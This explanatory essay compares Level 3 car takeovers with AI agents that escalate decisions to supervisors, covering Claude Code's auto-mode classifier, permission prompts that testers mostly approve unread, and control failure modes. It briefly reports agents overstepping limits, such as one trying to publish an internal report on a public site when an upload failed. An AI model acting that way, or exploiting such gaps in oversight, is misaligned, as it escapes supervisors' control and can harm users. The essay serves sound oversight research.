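# What Level 3 driving handovers teach about AI agents that escalate decisions to human supervisors

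## Level 3 driving and AI agents that ask for help

Level 3, or conditional, driving automation does all the driving under set conditions, typically on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat may look away and do something else, but must take over when the car signals. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, now often work with people on similar terms. The person does a different job while the agent works, and occasionally the agent passes them a decision that it should not make alone. Human-factors researchers have studied handovers in cars for about fifteen years. Handovers from AI agents are much newer, so the driving research is a natural place to look for warnings, provided that the two situations are alike.

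### What the driver and the car do at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The level numbers come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines each level by what the person, the automation and the rest of the vehicle do during driving and during the fallback when the automation cannot continue. The level applies to the feature in use at the moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on a country road and at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam.

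At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that the automation has no duty to warn anybody of a problem, and that the driver is supposed to notice it and intervene. The driver-assistance regulation from UNECE (2024), the United Nations commission behind many international vehicle rules, likewise keeps drivers responsible and requires them to monitor the road and the system permanently. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, summarizes this as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

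At Level 3 the automation does all the driving, including watching the road, as long as the car stays within the roads, speeds and weather for which its maker designed the feature. SAE calls the driver at this level a fallback-ready user. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which sets out the SAE roles, this person must be receptive to a request to intervene and to vehicle failures that affect the driving. Being receptive takes less attention than watching the road, so the driver may watch a film but may not nap. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the United Nations regulation that covers Level 3 systems for motorway-type roads, requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the driver unbuckles, or leaves the seat for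 more than a second, the car must prompt the driver to take over.

At Level 4, the automation also handles the fallback. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* gives an older SAE wording, in which the Level 4 system keeps driving even if the person doesn't respond to a request. But the two levels can share features. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that a revision of the standard clarified that a Level 3 car may have some automated fallback and a Level 4 car may send its occupants some alerts. The level therefore depends on whether the design relies on a person for the fallback, not on whether the car sends alerts or can stop automatically.

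The Level 3 market is small and unsettled. Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h for suitably equipped cars. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) notes that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 products, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. Other manufacturers are preparing to enter the market. Volkswagen has begun testing on public roads in Hefei, China, and wants the technology ready in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to start its "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous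 Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

### One takeover, from the car's limit to the driver's first input

When a Level 3 car approaches roadworks on a motorway while its driver watches a video on the central screen, the car must first detect that it is approaching something it cannot handle. Regulation 157 separates planned events, such as the motorway exit at the end of the route, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a truck. For a planned event, the car must request a handover early enough that it could still stop before the event. For an unplanned event, it must request one as soon as it detects the problem, so the length of the warning depends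 on how far ahead the car can detect it.

The car then issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving. Under the United Nations rules, the request combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and the video cuts out at the same time. Within four seconds the warning must become more insistent and include a vibration. Designers can also show from the start how urgent a request is. For a study on Dutch roads, Bazilinskyy and colleagues built a display loosely modelled on the Mercedes-Benz and BMW systems, with an orange screen for non-urgent requests and a red one for urgent requests. Before a tunnel, the screen turned orange first, then red only if the participant had not taken over.

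The automation keeps driving after the takeover request, though it may slow the car. The time budget is the time between the request and the last moment at which anyone can still prevent harm.

Meanwhile the driver has to stop watching the video, look up, work out what is happening and get back to the controls. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers define the start of the takeover in two ways. Some use the moment the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel, and others use the first deliberate control of the car. The review adopts deliberate control, on the grounds that physical readiness takes about the same time whatever the situation and is probably closer to a reflex. In practice researchers look for a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake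 pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. These thresholds are a proxy for what matters, since a startled driver could also cross them, but they are better evidence than a hand on the wheel that the driver is acting on some understanding of the road.

The takeover time is the time from the request to that first deliberate input. It varies considerably between drivers and situations, and it must leave enough of the time budget for the manoeuvre.

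The automation switches off when the driver holds the wheel and steers, brakes or accelerates. During a takeover request, holding the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking where the driver is looking. If the driver never responds, the car stops itself.

### AI agents and the four routes to a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Its working definition is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. By this definition, a chatbot that only answers questions becomes an agent once it is connected to an email account and a database.

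AI agents work alone for widely varying lengths of time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro was running research agents overnight and reviewing their finished work in the morning, so the reviewers were not watching while the agents worked.

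An agent's supervisor is the person who answers its requests, or whom others expect to step in when it goes wrong. That person can become involved in four ways.

A fixed rule can trigger a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. The rule depends on the type of action, regardless of whether the agent has doubts. Under Claude Code's original default, for example, the agent asked before every command and every file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* concedes that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. An agent on that setting is a poor match for a Level 3 car because the agent's supervisor can never look away.

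The agent can also decide on its own to ask for help. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed stretches of work in Claude Code to see why the agent had stopped. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to obtain a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. These percentages are approximate because Claude classified the cases. Most of these look like routine questions rather than emergencies. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can detect its own uncertainty to some degree, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Escalation is the usual word for an agent passing on a decision because it judges, or a rule specifies, that it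 should not decide alone.

On the third route, a separate monitor raises the alarm, even if the agent hasn't noticed anything wrong. Claude Code's "auto mode", the default for individual and team subscribers since August 2026, checks each action with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. It looks for actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own systems. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the old approval prompts return. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it and asked the user what to do next. A monitor like this settles most cases without involving the supervisor.

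Finally, the person may notice trouble unprompted. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users let far more actions through without approval than newcomers did, but they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. Anthropic reads this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible for programmers sitting at the screen where the agent is working.

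Only the permission prompt, the agent's own question and the monitor's alarm are requests. Noticing a problem unprompted works only if the person is already watching, as a Level 2 driver must be. A Level 3 driver can also override the car at any time, but Regulation 157 does not rely on this. It makes the car responsible for recognising every situation in which it must hand back control. Responsibility is often less clear with agents, because all four routes can be open at once. A company can easily tell its staff that the agent will ask when it needs them, which suggests they can look away like a Level 3 driver, while still assuming they will spot whatever the agent misses, which requires them to keep watching.

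### Approvers and observers

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, meaning the person or AI system that made the original request. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every step.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | When the agent turns to the user |
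|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work | Throughout, as a helper on call |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part | Often, and the user contacts the agent just as freely |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, preferences and direction | At chosen points, and when stuck |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Only at those points |
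| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Never |

Feng and colleagues use the example of a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An approver specifies beforehand which actions need consent. The agent then shows its plan without waiting for comments, and returns only when it needs something like a login, the key to an analysis tool or approval of the report's format. An observer receives the finished report and can follow the logs as the agent works, but cannot direct it. The approver therefore gets permission prompts and questions from the agent, while the observer has to notice problems alone unless someone adds a monitor. Feng and colleagues leave open what kind of monitoring would tell an observer when to use the off-switch.

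These five levels do not line up with the driving levels. The Level 3 driver is most like the approver, at level 4, who may do other things until a request arrives. The consultant is at level 3 but has little else in common with the driver, because the driver's whole job is to take direct control and a consultant may have no means of doing so. The observer could resemble either a Level 4 passenger, if the agent works in a sealed test environment where it can do no damage, or a Level 2 driver with fewer controls, if the company is relying on the observer to hit the off-switch in time.

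Other scales for agents define their levels differently, so "Level 3 agent" means very little unless the scale is named. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts action after human approval at its level A2 and states that its levels are not meant to be universal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which level 3 means an AI that collaborates as an equal. Even on a single scale, the user-role scale, AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* places that agent anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending on its settings.

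### An invented example: the overnight billing migration

In this invented case, an AI agent works overnight to move a company's billing records to a new database. Near the end, it compares the two databases and finds 200 records that do not match. It cannot tell whether the copying damaged them or the old records were already wrong. It messages its supervisor, who is doing something else and has not been following the job. A billing run that will charge customers from the new database starts in 15 minutes.

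This example has the same steps as the car's takeover. The mismatch is the limit the agent detected, the message is the request, and the 15 minutes before the run are the time budget. The takeover time ends when the supervisor deliberately acts on the problem, such as by postponing the run or telling the agent to go ahead. Opening the message doesn't count, just as putting a hand on the steering wheel doesn't.

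In this case the supervisor is an approver, and the agent decided on its own to send the message. A company rule requiring sign-off on every mismatch could also have triggered it, as could a monitor that compares the totals in the two databases. If the company had made the supervisor an observer and set up no monitor, the supervisor would have received no message, and the 200 records would go into the billing run unless the supervisor happened to open the logs in time.

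A driver who looks up can see much of the problem through the windscreen, while the supervisor sees a line of text and may have to search two databases to understand it. Unlike the driver, though, the supervisor doesn't have to take over. Once the supervisor makes one good decision about the 200 records or the timing of the run, the agent can carry on with the rest of the migration.

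## The Level 3 dilemma as an argument in five premises

The supervisor in the billing example had stopped following the migration because the agent was coping with it, and then had 15 minutes to decide about 200 records. This is a small case of the Level 3 dilemma: a system invites a person to disengage, yet depends on that person for occasional rapid rescue. A disengaged supervisor has lost both attention to the system and current knowledge of what it is doing. A rescue is human action that must come before a deadline to prevent harm. As an argument, the dilemma has five premises:

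1. Delegation that works leads supervisors to disengage.
2. The system still meets cases it cannot handle.
3. Some of these cases need human action before a deadline.
4. A disengaged person often cannot understand the problem and act in time.
5. Nothing else prevents the harm.

So some harm follows that an engaged person would have prevented.

The premises must all be true of the same case. An agent may face some urgent problems that an automatic safeguard catches, and other problems that no safeguard catches but that can wait until morning. Premises 3 and 5 would then each be true of some of its problems, but never of the same one, so the supervisor's absence would do no harm.

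The deadline also has to be long enough for a driver who has been following events but too short for one who hasn't. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, has listed situations in which a car needs its driver within seconds, according to Urgent Communications' *Vehicle-human handover at Level 3 still an unsolved challenge*. In one, the lane markings are faded or missing, and in another, the car in front suddenly changes lanes and reveals an obstacle. A driver who had been watching the road could probably deal with the faded markings. The obstacle may leave too little time for any driver, whether or not they were watching a film.

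### Bainbridge on skill, monitoring and rare events

The argument is much older than Level 3 cars. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out most of it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station had prompted calls to remove error-prone operators from such systems. Bainbridge was one of the researchers who explained why removing them would make matters worse, as Barry Strauch recounts in a 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*.

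Her starting point was that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. This is a good reason to believe premise 2. It also means that the cases that reach a person tend to be the hard ones, not a random sample of the work.

Bainbridge claimed that operators lose skills they do not practise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also lose knowledge of the plant, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills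 of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

She separated this slow decay from the loss of current knowledge, which can affect even an expert in full practice. Manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up predictions and half-made decisions, which are more useful than a list of readings. An operator who has to act at once has none of these and must work from minimal information. The billing supervisor is in the same position, however good they are with databases.

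Bainbridge was even more pessimistic about monitoring. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because they can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

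Operators get little practice at handling rare events, and no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later called this the "automation conundrum". *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) states that the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over. Such improvements make premise 2 true less often, but they make premises 1 and 4 true more often.

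Only part of Bainbridge's paper applies to Level 3. Her operators sat in a control room and their job was to monitor, whereas a Level 3 driver may watch a film and an agent's supervisor has other work. Her half-hour limit is therefore more relevant to Level 2 drivers and to people who must spot an agent's mistakes unprompted. Her account of the hurried takeover fits Level 3 much better. Lecture slides from NASA divide the failure to cope into not noticing that something is wrong and not understanding what is wrong. If the system has detected the problem, a takeover request or a message from an agent largely ensures that the person notices it, but they still have to work out what is wrong.

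Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add a reason for premise 2 that is specific to agents. Developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or how it might fail. They also extend Bainbridge's worry about experts losing their skills to people who learn a job with an agent from the start, and who may never acquire the skills they would need to correct it.

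### Which premises a designer can change

Premises 1 and 4 are about how people behave, which employers can influence only by working against a strong tendency. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention. Making people look is a weak remedy by itself. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* describes a Volvo test-track study in which alerts kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but almost 30% still let the car hit an object they had seen because they trusted the car to deal with it.

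Premises 1 and 4 are best read as tendencies to expect, whose strength in a particular workplace still has to be measured. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague's warning that the standard models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in real, complex systems. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations.

Premise 2 is about the automation's competence. Better engineering makes the premise true less often, but no designer can count on making it false in every case.

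Premises 3 and 5 depend on the task and the design. Premise 3 is false if every case the system cannot handle can wait for a person. Premise 5 is false if something other than the person prevents the harm, such as a safe default action that the system takes when no one answers in time. If either premise is false, the conclusion does not follow, even if the supervisor is completely disengaged and very slow.

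Bainbridge had already sorted industrial processes in roughly this way. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wanted the system to do it automatically. Where the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. The awkward cases are processes like an aircraft in flight, which can't just stop and so must be stabilised by a person or a machine.

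The conclusion is only that *some* harm follows, so to block it completely, a design must make premise 3 or premise 5 false in every case. If a design covers 95% of urgent cases, the dilemma remains in the other 5%. A Level 3 car, for example, offers partial cover by stopping itself if the driver never responds. This prevents many crashes, but a stationary car on a motorway can itself be a hazard.

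### The argument in four settings

The five premises give quite different results for different kinds of automation. The table applies them to a coding agent that needs approval for a command, the overnight billing agent, an agent repairing a live network, and a robotaxi that asks remote staff a question. The billing and network cases are invented. In the network case, an agent repairing a partial outage reroutes some traffic. The new route begins to overload, and the agent asks the engineer on call whether to undo the change or continue.

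| Premise | Coding agent awaiting approval | Overnight billing agent | Agent repairing a live network | Robotaxi asking remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The supervisor disengages | Often true | True by arrangement | Probably true if earlier repairs went well | True by design, since staff do not watch between requests |
| 2. The system meets cases it cannot handle | True | True: the 200 mismatched records | True: the overload | True: ambiguous scenes |
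| 3. Some cases need human action before a deadline | False: the command waits | True: billing starts in 15 minutes | True: the overload spreads | Mostly false: the car can wait or decide for itself |
| 4. A disengaged person often cannot act in time | Time is not the problem, but the person may misjudge | Unclear: postponing is easy, diagnosis is not | Probably true | Time is rarely the problem, but the person may misjudge |
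| 5. Nothing else prevents the harm | False: waiting prevents it | True, unless the billing run pauses by itself | True, unless the network can restore itself | Mostly false: the car drives itself and can pull over |
| Does the conclusion follow? | No | Yes, until the company changes the schedule | Yes | Mostly no |

The coding agent is the clearest case in which the dilemma fails. An unanswered permission prompt delays the work, but the command does not run. The remaining danger is that the person approves too easily. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, and although most of those commands are probably harmless, some approvals must be close to automatic. This differs from the Level 3 failure, in which the driver causes harm by not acting in time. More time would help that driver, but it would do little for someone who approves commands without using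 the time they already have to think.

This result holds only while the agent has to wait for an answer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for agents that customers run through the company's API. On simple tasks, 87% of the agents' individual actions have some form of human oversight, compared with only 67% on complex tasks. Agents therefore get less oversight on the tasks where they are most likely to get into difficulty, and an agent that acts without approval may do damage before anyone can answer.

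In the billing case as described, the run goes ahead if the supervisor does not respond, and customers may get wrong bills. The supervisor has fifteen minutes, which is only the lower end of the time that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves to get a feel for a plant, so a full diagnosis of the 200 records may well be impossible. But the supervisor only needs to know that something is wrong to postpone the run, and the message already provides that information. The company could therefore also have the run postponed automatically whenever the records do not match. This is Bainbridge's simple and cheap shutdown, and it makes premise 5 false.

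The live network is the closest match to a Level 3 car, and in some respects it is worse. If the agent stops, the overload continues. Undoing the last change may restore the original outage, or may fail if other equipment has already adjusted to the new route. The engineer has to find out what the agent changed and in what order, while the situation keeps changing. Like Bainbridge's aircraft, the network needs stabilising. Unlike an engineer who had followed the repair, one who was asleep ten minutes ago would not have a fair chance of doing this quickly.

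Waymo denies that its robotaxis share the problem of relying on a person who has not been watching to answer within seconds. In a letter of February 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company says that its remote staff do not monitor cars and respond only when a car sends a request. The car keeps driving while it waits, usually resolves the question before anyone replies, and can reject the advice. The requests are not for help avoiding collisions, and the car can find a place to pull over if the connection fails. About 70 of these staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. If this description is accurate, premises 3 and 5 are both false for nearly all requests.

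An incident in Austin, Texas, shows what can still go wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

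Nothing in the preliminary account suggests a deadline. The car had stopped and could have stayed there, so waiting a minute for a better-informed answer would have had very little downside. Any harm would have come from a wrong permission, as with the coding agent. Waymo measures its remote staff on handling time as well as correctness, so they may feel some pressure to be quick even when nothing on the road requires it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, points out that the incident also casts doubt on the car's ability to reject bad advice. The matter is still open. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

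### Whether better automation lowers total harm anyway

Someone could accept the whole argument and still object that total harm may fall if a better system fails much less often, even though its supervisors rescue a smaller share of the failures. Young and Stanton (2023) take this objection seriously in *To automate or not to automate*, citing modelling by Kalra and Groves which suggests that automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years.

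To see when the objection works, let *N* be the number of failures that need a rescue and *r* the share that people rescue. The number that cause harm is then *N* × (1 − *r*).

| System | Failures needing rescue | Share rescued | Failures causing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older automation, engaged supervisors | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Much better automation, disengaged supervisors | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Somewhat better automation, disengaged supervisors | 20 | 40% | 12 |

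The new system does less harm than the old one if it has 10 failures, even though the rescue rate has more than halved, but it does more harm if it has 20. The two systems do equal harm at just under 17 failures, so the new system has to remove more than 83% of the old system's failures to make up for the drop in rescues. If it removes at least 90%, it cannot do more harm than the old system, even if its supervisors never rescue anything.

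The dilemma therefore does not show that more automation is always worse, but its conclusion still holds. If the supervisors of the much better system had stayed as engaged as before, they would have rescued nine of the ten failures instead of four. The total number of harmful failures has fallen by four, but an engaged person would have prevented five of the six that remain.

Young and Stanton draw a stronger conclusion. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, designers should hold automation back until it can take over a task completely, because anything in between only causes problems. They question whether the life-saving estimates allow for the effect of automation on the people supervising it. This criticism is fair, because a forecaster who expected 20 failures and assumed that supervisors would still rescue 90% of them would predict 2 harmful failures when there would be 12. But correcting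 the forecast does not show that the total number of harmful failures always rises. The 10-failure system is also an in-between arrangement, and it does better than the old one.

Their proposal to use the same technology to inform people instead of replacing them is more persuasive. For instance, a system could warn a driver about the gap to the car in front rather than control the speed. If such help cut the failures only from 100 to 50 but people still rescued 90% of them, 5 would cause harm, slightly fewer than with the much better automation. But drivers or programmers might not stay that engaged, and this approach would give up the main attraction of Level 3, which is that the person can do something else.

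The software company Hyrax reports that human testers in Anthropic's trial of safeguards for coding agents caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The classifier stops more of the agent's mistakes from doing damage but does not make them rarer, so the gain comes from weakening premise 5.

These calculations favor automation because they count every failure equally. A failure that deletes a customer database matters more than several that delay a software release, and Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks suggests that the failures that remain after an improvement may be harder to fix. The rescue rate may also keep falling as supervisors lose their skills. But designers have options besides the old system and the new one. If the much better system had a safe default action that dealt with half of the six failures its supervisors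 missed, only three would cause harm, without supervisors having to pay closer attention.

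## Whether delegation makes supervisors stop checking

Premise 1 of the dilemma, that better automation makes supervisors disengage, was only an assumption in the worked example. There is now some evidence about it from both cars and AI agents.

Delegation can weaken checking in two ways. When a system rarely requests anything, its supervisor loses track of the task. A driver who has watched videos for 40 minutes knows nothing about the lorry in the next lane, however carefully they respond to the takeover request. Supervisors also learn to approve requests without reading them when the requests are constant and nearly always turn out to be harmless. A programmer who is at the screen and knows exactly what the agent is working on may still approve the one command that deletes a database.

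Approving requests without reading them can be a reasonable use of a supervisor's time. Suppose a programmer gets 100 permission prompts a day, and one in 2,000 is for a command that would do real damage. At ten seconds each, reading them all properly takes about five and a half hours for every dangerous command, spread over 20 working days. That is worthwhile if the command would wipe out a month's work, but not if it would wipe out an afternoon's. The programmer also learns very little about whether reading matters, because 1,999 out of 2,000 approvals turn out fine.

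Drivers in Level 3 cars mostly lose track of what is happening on the road, since a car may ask them to take over only once per trip. With permission prompts, the problem is mostly that people approve requests without checking them. A company that cuts its agent's prompts from 100 a day to two may therefore replace the second problem with the first. Supervisors have good reason to read two prompts a day, but they may have stopped following the agent's work by the time one arrives.

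### A week of commuting in a Level 3 simulator

Takeover experiments typically put each driver in a simulator once, for less than an hour, too short a time to show what people do when the novelty wears off. For *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 drivers use a simulator at the University of Nottingham on five consecutive days. Each day's half-hour "commute" had about 20 minutes of Level 3 automation in the middle. The drivers, 27 men and 22 women with an average age of 32, were mostly university staff and postgraduates. The researchers told them that they might have to resume driving, "given appropriate notice", and asked them to bring whatever they would want to use on such a journey. Most used their phones, some read, and a few slept.

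On a normal day, the car gave a 60-second warning to prepare, followed by a 10-second request to resume control. On day four, bad weather ended the automation early, and the drivers got only 10 seconds' notice, with an urgent alarm.

The drivers spent about a third of the automated stretch looking at the road on day one, but less than 20% by day five. Their trust in the car, which started at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, generally rose over the week and did not drop after the emergency. They did notice the emergency, because their ratings of how demanding the situation was jumped that day. But the car had warned them as promised and they had taken over, so to them the episode could look like proof that the arrangement works.

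Drivers, though, were already looking away about two-thirds of the time on day one, before they had seen how well the car worked. Premise 1 attributes disengagement to delegation that works, but here most of it came from inviting drivers to look away, and the rest came from their experience of the car working well over the week.

The drivers' takeovers improved over the week. On day one, they drifted on average more than two metres to the left of the lane's centre, well into the next lane, and did not get back within the first ten seconds of manual driving. On days two and three, they needed about eight seconds to return to their lane. On days four and five, they stayed in it, although still well off centre. The smallest deviation came on day four, straight after the emergency. Large and colleagues suspect that the alarm roused the drivers and focused their attention.

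So over time the drivers watched the road less but steered better when they took over. This counts against the idea that premise 4, that a disengaged person can't act in time, simply follows from premise 1. But steering improves with practice, and some of the practice must have been with the simulator itself. Steering is also a poor measure of whether a driver understood the traffic. Mirror checks are a better one, and drivers did badly on them. In the day-four emergency, none of the drivers whose display showed only an instruction to resume control checked the right-hand mirror before taking over, and fewer than 4% checked the left. When the display first showed an instruction to check for hazards, about 36% checked both. Traffic was light and nobody had to change lanes, so skipping the mirrors did them no harm.

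The experiment also had no group of drivers who watched the road throughout, so we can't tell from it how much worse the disengaged drivers were. Five takeovers in five days is a lot of practice, and the owner of a very good Level 3 car might get far less, which was Bainbridge's point about rare events.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

The largest test of rubber-stamping is a trial Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, the classifier in Claude Code's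 auto mode.

The testers blocked only 13.6% of the commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction supplies the rest:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the check and the tester, the two together would have stopped 943, six more than the check's 937. That is an improvement of about half a percentage point. A company that keeps permission prompts as a second layer behind an automated check should not expect much from them, at least if its staff behave like these testers.

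The testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This is what one would expect if harmless prompts teach people to stop reading. The low early rate is more surprising, because fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83% of the dangerous commands got through before the prompts could have worn anybody down much. Perhaps the testers had brought the habit of not reading prompts from their normal jobs, or perhaps they didn't care much what happened to a stranger's test environment.

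The second possibility is the trial's main weakness. A tester loses nothing by approving the deletion of a made-up database, so a programmer whose own database is at stake would presumably look harder. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point in each session. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may just have been the ones who clicked fastest.

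Anthropic was also defending a decision, since it published the results in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The same announcement claimed that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic had been more cautious in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It reported that the automated check of that time missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and warned that the check was no replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure. The August trial doesn't contradict this, because it compared the check with people clicking through prompts in the usual way, not with careful reviewers. A day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison readily accepted that constant approvals do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check would still have let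 through 11% of the commands.

These limits make the exact figure of 13.6% a poor guide to real offices, but the gap between the testers and the automated check is large enough that it would remain even if that figure were much too low. If programmers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss about 59% of them. To match the automated check, they would need more than six times the testers' rate.

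Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the trial because users picked their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, but it does concern people who had something to lose.

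### What people still read and when they still step in

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. If they had stopped caring about the agent's work, they would approve the plans too. Plans arrive less often, concern the user's own goals, and need the user's opinion, whereas a permission prompt covers one technical step in a job the user has already agreed to.

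The contrast suggests that inattention depends more on the type of request than on the type of person. It doesn't prove that users would catch a dangerous plan, because many of the 39% must be plans that were safe but not what the user wanted, and nobody knows how many bad ones got through.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some time either switched off the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Without an automated check, many of these people would realistically have had no check at all.

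The best evidence that experienced users keep paying attention comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents. The company analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified them so that no employee had to read users' conversations. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it saw only isolated actions by agents that customers had built. The findings about experience therefore come only from Claude Code, where Anthropic compared newer accounts with those that had completed more sessions.

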